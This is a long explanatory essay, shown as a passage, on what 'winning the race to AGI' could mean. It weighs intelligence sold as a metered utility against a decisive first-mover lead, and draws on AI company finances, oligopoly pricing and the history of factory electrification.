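# What "winning the race to AGI" would mean: selling intelligence as a utility or gaining a decisive first-mover advantage

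## What the race is for and what counts as a lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Several American and Chinese companies are trying to build it, and politicians, executives and journalists often call the effort a race. Many of them expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

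People disagree about what the winner of a race to AGI would get. Some expect AGI to become a metered service like electricity, with a few suppliers selling similar products by the unit. The first developer would then have a good business but close competitors. Others expect the first developer to gain a permanent lead, because its AI would advance its research, economy or armed forces too quickly for anyone to catch up. A country that came second by six months would lose some export revenue if AGI were a utility, but might lose its independence if the winner's lead were permanent.

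### Who is racing

The leading American firms include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The other contest is between states, chiefly the United States and China. Governments mostly leave building models to companies. They take part by deciding who may buy advanced chips, how easily data centres can be built and how hard to push hospitals, ministries and armies to adopt the technology.

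A firm and its government can want different things. If Anthropic takes OpenAI's customers, OpenAI loses but the United States doesn't. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, manages the relationship with China on AI. He warned a House of Representatives committee against letting the large AI laboratories capture their regulators and called for more open AI models, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. More open models would presumably cost those laboratories some sales.

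### A finish line nobody has agreed on

Definitions of AGI differ more than they first appear to. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", one of several definitions that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects and criticises. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with the kinds of tests psychologists give people and combines the results into a score, where 100% means AGI. A system could easily do well by one definition and badly by another. For example, a model might score very well on tests of reading and reasoning and still be unable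 to do most jobs.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's ladder of levels, psychological test batteries like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, and AI researcher François Chollet's approach, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Under economic definitions the answer was unclear, because there was too little evidence on how much labour the systems replace. The study's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and one person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts carry little weight now. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because it comes from what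 each definition measures and better models will not remove it.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Naming a test would not have settled everything, because a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that carried the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next.

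Microsoft and OpenAI had plenty of lawyers and a commercial reason to define AGI precisely, but they stopped trying after two attempts. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces the companies' attempts to settle when that would be in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under an agreement that came to light in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, the companies amended the deal so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

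"Superintelligence" is an even vaguer term, at least in American official usage. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* gives the full text of an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to cover a spam filter. The phrase already had a technical meaning, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. But when Bessent spoke that November of a US-China dialogue on "superintelligence", he was using the administration's word for AI in general.

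People who use "superintelligence" in its older sense disagree about whether it exists. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Elon Musk then said that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice.

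There is therefore no event that both sides would recognise as reaching AGI first, so anyone who wants to know who is ahead has to measure something else.

### How models reach customers and rivals

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Training a model takes an enormous amount of calculation before anyone can use it, and running it takes a little more for each request, which adds up when there are many users. A shortage of chips can therefore hold back a developer both in building its next model and in serving its current one.

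Most of the leading American developers sell metered access to their models, often through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model over the internet. The customer pays by the amount of text or other data processed, counted in small units called tokens. The model stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can raise the price, refuse a customer or switch the service off.

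The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, alter it and run it. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House calls for more American models of this kind, partly because many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside supplier. If a free model is nearly as good as a metered one, the seller of the metered one cannot charge much above the cost of running it. Economists call it commoditisation when competing products become so alike that their prices fall towards cost.

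Distillation copies a model without access to its weights. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of requests and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Metered access is enough to do this, so it is hard to sell a frontier model and keep its abilities exclusive. Bessent told the House committee that "distill" is "a polite scientific word for steal". On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way from American models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, since at least late 2024. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports the accusation and the agencies' more tentative suggestion that the Chinese government may have known.

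### Three ways to be ahead

Being "ahead" can mean at least three different things. A lead in capability means having the model that can do the most. A lead in hardware means having more and better chips, and the data centres and power to run them. A lead in use means that more of an economy's firms, public bodies and people use AI. Each lead can help with the others but doesn't guarantee them, and different parties can hold different leads.

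In the autumn of 2026, the leads in capability and in hardware belonged to different firms, even within one country. OpenAI had Astra, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced on the strength of that model that AGI had arrived. The gaps between countries also differed in size. The same Straits Times report describes Chinese open-weight models as nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost to the user, which suggests a narrow gap in capability. In advanced chips, however, Bessent told the House committee that the United States had "a substantial lead". A wide lead in hardware evidently does not produce an equally wide lead in models. DeepSeek had given an early example in January 2025 with its model R1, which it trained on reduced-specification Nvidia chips made for sale in China under US export controls.

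The American position looked least secure in the use of AI. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House wrote that the bottleneck was "not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications" but slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, and it singled out healthcare. A country can have the best models and chips and still have hospitals that do not use them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, makes a similar point in the Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He takes the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving and thinks models do not lack raw intelligence, but he allows that they still need specialist knowledge, context and know-how to be useful in other fields.

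A lead in use can mean that more of a country's own economy runs on AI, or that more of the world runs on that country's AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has the second meaning in mind in a remark quoted by TRT World. He says the main factor in the race is "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", and that whoever gets there first will be hard to displace. This is a convenient view for Smith, since Microsoft sells software to much of the world. Cheap open-weight models matter a great deal to this kind of lead, because a government in Africa or South-East Asia may well choose a slightly weaker model that it can run on its own machines over a stronger one that a foreign company can switch off.

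### What governments say winning is

The Action Plan, which the administration published in July 2025, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will decide the world's standards for the technology and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The introduction does not mention AGI. It compares the contest to the space race, which is an odd comparison because the Moon landing happened on a particular day, while a country's AI ecosystem can be the largest one year and the second largest the next. The plan's measures are better suited to building an ecosystem than to reaching a single milestone: fewer regulations, more data centres and power plants, faster adoption at home, and exports that leave allies "building on American technology".

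Bessent's language is much starker. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he said in April 2026, as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He added that nothing else would matter if China were to "pull away" on AI, and indicated that the large US defence budget would not protect the country. That is much closer to a permanent lead than to a larger market share. The remarks seem to have been aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, an audience that would give him reason to make the stakes sound high. Two months later Bessent was preparing for talks in Shenzhen. He expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models there, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*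 (2026). The two governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

China's cabinet, the State Council, sets its headline AI targets in terms of adoption. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), released that August and usually called the "AI Plus" plan, calls for AI to be deeply integrated into six fields by 2027, among them industry, consumption and public governance. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and by 2035 China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society". The plan's overall requirements set no threshold of machine ability and name no rival. Because the rate counts devices along with agents, it measures how far the technology has spread but is a poor measure of how much work it does. Beijing has also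 cared about rank, since in 2017 the State Council set the goal of China becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

Some critics question the idea of a race itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the story of a race with China while seeking defence contracts and lighter regulation. It also describes how the belief spread among officials under President Biden that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media and the public in both countries talked about DeepSeek. US officials took DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as evidence that export controls were leaking and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took them as evidence that the controls had failed. Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies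 spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof that there is a race. That seems right about the rhetoric, and it is a good reason to discount what interested parties say about the stakes, but it doesn't settle how much a real lead in capability, hardware or use would be worth.

On that there are four main views.

- The winner sells intelligence by the meter: several firms offer similar models, competition pushes the price towards cost, and being first earns a good margin for a while.
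- The country that uses AI most widely wins, because the gains go to whichever economy puts the technology to work in the most places, no matter who invented it.
- The first mover gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.
- The leader outgrows everyone else, as AI raises growth and growth pays for more AI, until it has what the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

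## The view that the winner sells intelligence by the meter

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known statement of this view on 11 March 2026, at the investment firm BlackRock's infrastructure conference in Washington. He described a future in which people buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter", as they now buy electricity or water. He also predicted that every other developer's business would look like selling tokens (Rev transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He said the price would depend on the model's size and how much reasoning it does, and that a customer with a valuable enough problem might one day spend billions of dollars on it.

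Altman was explaining why OpenAI pays for data centres so far ahead of its revenue. He said that if OpenAI has too little capacity, either it can't sell intelligence or the price rises until intelligence goes mainly to rich people. This was partly a sales pitch. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion, and Dellinger (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* that the interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on the company's board.

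Altman did not claim that OpenAI would be the only seller. When Ogunlesi asked about China, he compared deep learning, the method behind current models, to the transistor, which was very hard to discover but whose principle later became clear to everyone. He expects the ideas behind AI to become equally well known, and to "fit on a T-shirt". The chipmaker TSMC can still do things nobody else can because it has so much operating knowledge, and Altman thinks AI firms will differ in similar ways, perhaps most of all in how much infrastructure they have. If he is right, a firm that reaches AGI first gains little unless it can also serve many customers cheaply.

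### Why there would be several sellers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific forecast in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expects AI to have three or perhaps four suppliers, like cloud computing, which rents out computers over the internet. Monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, where each new user makes the service more useful to the others. In cloud computing, the cost of entry limits the number of firms. A newcomer with $100 billion would be betting that it could also learn everything the existing firms know how to do, and its entry would lower the profits that attracted it.

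The cost of entry is high. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model requires, and three of them have had little success.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects customers to prevent any one company from taking the whole AI market. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, he recalled investors telling him that Amazon had already won cloud computing and Microsoft was too late. Nadella, who had competed against Oracle and IBM, did not believe them, because companies that buy technology insist on more than one supplier. He expects them to do the same with AI models, and thinks open-source models will limit what closed ones can charge. He allows that a consumer product like ChatGPT might be different.

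Nadella went further in a later conversation with Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. He said a company that develops models may suffer a "winner's curse", in which it does all the hard work and is then "one copy away from that being commoditized". The money would go to firms that hold the customer's data and make the software around the model. Such a firm could train an open model further on its own data and send most tasks to it. If a developer charged too much, Nadella said, "I'll substitute you".

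Microsoft is that kind of firm, so the forecast suits Nadella. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst who joined the interview, countered that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen during 2025 from well below 40% to above 60%, even though there were more Chinese open models than ever. Nadella admitted that the old idea of building a successful company by putting a thin layer of software over someone else's model had "probably gotten debunked".

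Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that most customers need the best model. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares developers to carmakers that keep raising top speeds. Racing drivers care about a car that does 500 miles an hour, but to everyone else it is no better than one that does 100. The contest may therefore be over "a smaller and smaller segment that needs the very best", which he says includes cybersecurity, military work and some cutting-edge research. He also points out that network effects are weak, since one person can use ChatGPT while a colleague uses Claude, and that switching has so far been fairly easy.

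The car comparison works only if people want the same things from a better model as from the old one. Amodei accepts that a smarter chatbot doesn't help the average consumer very much, but he attributes this to the limits of chatbots and says better models make new products possible. Sales support him so far. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Some of those customers probably took whichever model Anthropic offered by default, but the figure would be surprising if most people already had all the intelligence they can use.

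### How a model makes money

Amodei gave Patel round numbers for the costs and revenue of a single model. The model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion overall. But that year the developer also spends $10 billion on training the next model, so the company loses money even though each model makes a profit. Amodei expects the company to become profitable once training budgets stop growing so quickly. Patel objected that a developer that stopped training new models would profit for about two months, then lose its margin because it no longer had the best model.

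Patel's objection is based on the most a customer will pay for the better model, which is the price of the next best model plus however much more the better one is worth to that customer.

Suppose a company wants a model to read contracts of 30,000 tokens each and write a 4,000-token memo on every one. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the list price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that price, each contract costs 30 cents to read and 20 cents to write up, or 50 cents in total.

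The other numbers here are invented. A rival charges 20 cents per contract, but its model makes more mistakes, which cost another 30 cents in lawyer's time to correct. The company will therefore pay up to 50 cents for the better model. If the developer charges 50 cents and spends 10 cents running the model, it earns 40 cents per contract and recovers a $1 billion training bill after 2.5 billion contracts.

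Now the rival releases an improved model at 15 cents, and correcting its extra mistakes costs only 5 cents. The leader can charge no more than 20 cents, even though its own model is as good as before. At that price, the leader earns 10 cents per contract and needs 10 billion contracts to recover the same bill.

A customer whose contracts are simple enough for both models to get right, like Furman's ordinary driver, would never have paid the leader more than the rival's price. One reason for a developer to sell several models at different prices is to charge such customers less without giving everyone the same discount.

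### What several equal sellers can charge

Amodei's argument that three or four firms would still make a profit comes from a standard economic model named after Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it. If the firms are identical, the result is:

(P − c)/P = 1/(n × e)

P is the price, c is the cost of supplying one more unit, and n is the number of sellers. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The left-hand side is the seller's margin, the share of the price left after subtracting c.

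The formula comes from a seller's decision about whether to supply one more unit. The seller receives the price P for that unit, but the extra supply slightly lowers the price of everything it already sells. If it sells q units out of a total of Q, it keeps expanding until P + q × (dP/dQ) equals c, the cost of one more unit, where dP/dQ is the change in price for each extra unit on the market. By the definition of elasticity, −dP/dQ equals P/(e × Q). Substituting this in gives a margin of q/(e × Q), and q/Q is 1/n when the sellers are equal. One of four equal sellers bears only a quarter of the revenue lost to a lower price, so it keeps expanding past the point where a monopolist, which bears all of it, would stop.

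With an elasticity of 1.5 and a running cost of 10 cents, the results are:

| Equal sellers | Margin | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 30 cents |
| 2 | 33% | 15 cents |
| 3 | 22% | 12.9 cents |
| 4 | 17% | 12 cents |

Adding a second seller makes by far the biggest difference to customers, and adding a fourth hardly matters to them. But firms still have to pay for training out of their margins. At a 17% margin, each firm needs about $6 billion in sales to recover $1 billion in training costs.

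The formula assumes that the models are interchangeable and that firms compete through how much they can supply. The second assumption is reasonable while chips are scarce. If two firms with identical models both had plenty of spare chips, each could take the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the price would fall almost to the running cost. Differences between the models raise margins. Amodei thinks AI models differ more than cloud services do, and that they are even good at different kinds of coding.

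An elasticity above 1 also means customers spend more in total when the price falls. At 1.5, a 10% price cut raises use by about 17% and spending by about 5%. Nadella saw something like this in India, where Microsoft sold few servers but did far more business once customers could pay for computing by the meter. Commoditisation could therefore leave AI companies with thin margins in a very large industry.

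### Selling to a company

A bank or hospital needs much longer to put a model to work than the minute it takes a person to sign up for a chatbot. The company first chooses how to access the model. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's own API or through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, according to Sacra. Many companies already have a contract with one of these platforms, which can save them from approving a new supplier. Cloud providers accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

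Procurement and compliance also delay adoption. Amodei said that when a large company adopts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the lawyers have to approve it, and someone has to set up access for all the staff and change the security permissions. The company may also have to rewrite old software that checks code before release. An individual developer can skip most of this, so Amodei expects individuals and start-ups to adopt a new product many months before a large food company does.

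The model also needs access to the company's records and software. Anthropic's system uses connectors that let Claude read outside data and operate other programs, along with reusable sets of instructions for particular jobs. Permissions matter because an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) may need to see a supplier's invoices but should not be able to open the payroll. Nadella expects every agent to need its own identity, computer, security settings and a record of what it did. Some companies can't manage this on their own. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes Ode, a joint venture that Anthropic launched to place its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry.

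Charging by the token is simple, but it ignores what the tokens are worth. In Amodei's example, advice to restart a Mac is worth a few cents, while advice to a drug company to move part of a molecule may be worth tens of millions of dollars. He expects some developers to charge by results, or by the hour as people do for labour. Charging by results would require the customer and the seller to agree first on what counts as a result. Nadella expects Microsoft to charge for each agent as well as each human user. He thinks subscriptions, each with a set amount of use, will last because companies can budget for them.

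Amodei still thinks the API will survive. Every few months, better models make new uses possible, and the API lets a thousand people try them before anyone knows which will become a successful product.

Once a company has set up a model's connections and permissions and its staff have got used to it, replacing it means redoing much of that work, even if a rival's model is just as good. The automation company Zapier polled 500 US executives, and ITPro reports that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. That figure overstates lock-in, because a company that can't cope with losing its supplier overnight might still be able to switch over six months.

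The contracts bind customers much less than the poll suggests. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, advises customers to resist long-term contracts and consider using several models.

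Anthropic has had more success selling additional products to existing customers. Among those that spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, the share using both its developer platform and at least one of its applications rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A customer that uses both has more to replace if it leaves.

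### How far AI resembles electricity

A power company usually has a local monopoly, because running a second set of cables down every street would be wasteful. It also sells an interchangeable product, since a kilowatt-hour from a gas plant runs a fridge just as well as one from a wind farm. Customers can't easily go elsewhere, so a regulator typically controls the company's prices.

AI developers have no equivalent of the cables. A company can send one request to Claude and the next to ChatGPT, or let software choose between them. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has an "auto" setting that does this. The cloud platforms come closest because they carry so much of the traffic, but there are several and they compete.

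Models are interchangeable for some jobs but not for others. On Vercel, a platform that directs developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, TechCentral.ie reports. These developers have chosen to compare models, so they probably switch more readily than most companies, but even they seem to use cheap models for bulk work and pay much more for jobs where quality matters.

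Developers also set their own prices. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%. Governments could in principle regulate AI as a utility, but for now competition is the main limit on prices.

Regulation protects a power company as well as restricting it. Mak (2026), in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, notes that regulators can prevent power companies from recovering spending on technology through higher rates. But when the regulator approves a cost, the company's customers must pay it. An AI developer has no such guarantee. By November 2026, Anthropic had spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes much of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage" (quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi).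 In June, its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of work that they had not yet received.

Power stations last for decades, while Anthropic's customers move to a new model within months. In this respect, an AI company is like a business that has to rebuild its power station every year. Altman's comparison of AI to a utility is strongest for customers, who could come to use intelligence for almost anything and pay for as much as they use.

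### Revenue, losses and falling prices

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and almost $17 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net losses over the nine months were about $104 billion, but most of that comes from accounting for financial instruments such as notes that convert into shares.

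OpenAI is losing much more, with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Annualised revenue combines active subscriptions with a projection of recent use over a full year, so it is not money the company has already received.

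People familiar with OpenAI's finances blamed the slowdown largely on GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after the company released GPT-6 in September, but GPT-6.2 impressed customers less. We would expect this pattern if customers pay for a model's advantage over the alternatives. It also suggests a lead is worth a lot of money for as long as it lasts.

Anthropic's accounts look like Amodei's example. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.28 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Its margin over the cost of serving was about 85%, before staff and other costs. Four equal sellers of identical models could earn that much only if the elasticity of demand were about 0.3, meaning that customers barely reacted to price. That is hard to believe, because customers send half their text to cheaper models. More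 likely, Anthropic's customers don't see other models as equivalent, or chips have been too scarce for competitors to undercut it.

Even so, prices for a fixed level of ability are falling extremely fast. Morningstar, an investment research company, calculates that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, or about sevenfold a year. Altman claimed that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem from OpenAI's models fell 1,000-fold in roughly 16 months. The two figures measure different things, and Altman was describing his own company's product, presumably using a favourable example. Even at the slower rate, a job that costs $1 today would cost about 2 cents in two years.

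The metered view therefore describes last year's models well. Their abilities are already nearly a commodity, and customers can choose among many suppliers. At the frontier, Anthropic still earns margins far above those of an ordinary commodity seller. It can keep them only by repeatedly producing better models, and it warns investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Furman sees a danger for the whole industry because investors are paying for companies that dominate their markets as Google dominates search. If competition drives prices down instead, he expects a bear market and real problems in the credit system.

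### When one seller would take the whole market

Nadella accepts that his argument would fail under some conditions. Patel asked him to imagine a model that learns on the job, as people do. Copies of it would work throughout the economy, and everything they learned would go back into the same model. Nadella replied that if only one model were that widely used, saw all the data and kept learning, "that's game set match and you shut shop". He also said that a model far ahead of all the others would take the whole market.

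He doesn't expect either to happen. Companies use several kinds of database because they have different needs, and he thinks they will use several models for the same reason. One model might gain an advantage by learning from use in a particular industry or country, but he doubts it would do so in all of them at once. This is a reasonable inference from the software business, but it is weaker as a forecast about AGI, because a system that can do most cognitive work is by definition less specialised than a database.

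Amodei raised a different possibility, that AI models could build other AI models without much human help. He thinks this ability could spread until anyone could build anything and no company had a lasting advantage, though only long after the first very powerful systems. His company, Anthropic, describes a more immediate advantage in its share prospectus. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

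## The view that the country that uses AI most widely wins

If several firms sell metered access to similar models, any country that can pay can buy roughly the same intelligence. Countries would then differ mainly in how they use it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies this idea to the United States and China. It predicts a marathon over diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, whereas many people in American national security expect a sprint that one country will win within a few years by introducing AGI. Most of the paper sets out how the United States should run the marathon.

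Other versions of the argument differ on how much it matters to have the most advanced models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the United States won't win just because OpenAI's models beat DeepSeek's on tests, since the greatest benefits go to countries that get from invention to widespread use. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China, including one to innovate and one to integrate AI into the economy, so they think being first matters but isn't enough. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, subtracts the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption from the gains. By that measure, a country that adopts AI quickly and carelessly could end up behind a slower one.

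### Why the inventor need not benefit most

Much of the history behind this view comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving for a long time and are useful in almost every industry. They raise productivity only once each industry has changed its equipment and methods to suit them. In an interview with Schneider, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding said this has often taken four or five decades. The country whose industries adapt most widely has faster productivity growth throughout that time, becomes the leading economic power and can convert its wealth into military strength.

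Ding thinks Britain led the first industrial revolution because iron machinery spread through its whole economy. He gives less credit to inventors such as James Watt than to the many mechanics who could install and adapt the machines. Between about 1870 and 1914, Germany was strong in advanced chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by using interchangeable parts to make products from sewing machines to bicycles. American universities helped by training practical mechanical engineers all over the country.

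Ding's later cases are countries that led in research or in new industries and still fell behind. The Soviet Union had many scientists and spent heavily on research, but its planned economy was bad at spreading new methods. Japan gained a large share of the consumer electronics market in the 1980s and reached about 90% of American total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), but then stalled. He attributes this partly to a shortage of software engineers, which slowed the spread of computers through the rest of the economy.

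Each of these cases has other explanations. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation, and central planning harmed the Soviet economy in many ways besides slowing its use of computers. The cases do show that a country can be excellent at research and still lose economically. But in all of them, rival countries could learn the new methods. Wellisz (2024) concludes in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that no country can monopolise a technology like AI. Ding's cases can't show what would happen if one did, because none of them involves a monopoly.

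People who accept the theory disagree about which country it favours. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China is far from being a science and technology superpower, judged by how well it spreads technology. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deployment, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. These claims are partly about different parts of the economy. A government can direct AI into ports and power grids, but Ding thinks most productivity growth comes from small and medium-sized firms, which are harder to direct and observe.

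China's "AI Plus" plan suggests that its government is running this kind of race. An article in War on the Rocks finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term. It also says many of China's AI data centres are reportedly unused, which is a bad sign for a country trying to win by using AI more widely.

### How electricity changed factories

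Electrification is the best-documented example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used it to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

Before factories had electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to smaller shafts and then to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of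 the work.

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. It let one department work overtime without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped only part of the factory. A few firms went further and put a motor on every machine, which is called unit drive. They could then remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cranes could move freely overhead, and the roof no longer had to support tonnes of metal.

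Cheaper power was only a small part of the gain. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of a factory's coal, but energy was about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of the total cost. The new layouts were worth much more. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive, and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. If output rises by 25%, the cost of labour and machinery for each product falls by a fifth. Firms with good results were presumably more likely to report them, but the benefit would be large even at half that size.

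The gains took much longer to appear in national statistics. The table uses data from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, with both productivity measures set to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric share of factory power capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
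| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the two decades to 1919 and by 72% in the next decade. The electric share measures the capacity of the motors factories had installed, so it probably overstates how much of the work electricity did by 1929. With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, which had to be big enough for that machine's heaviest load. The combined capacity of those motors was often five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same group of machines.

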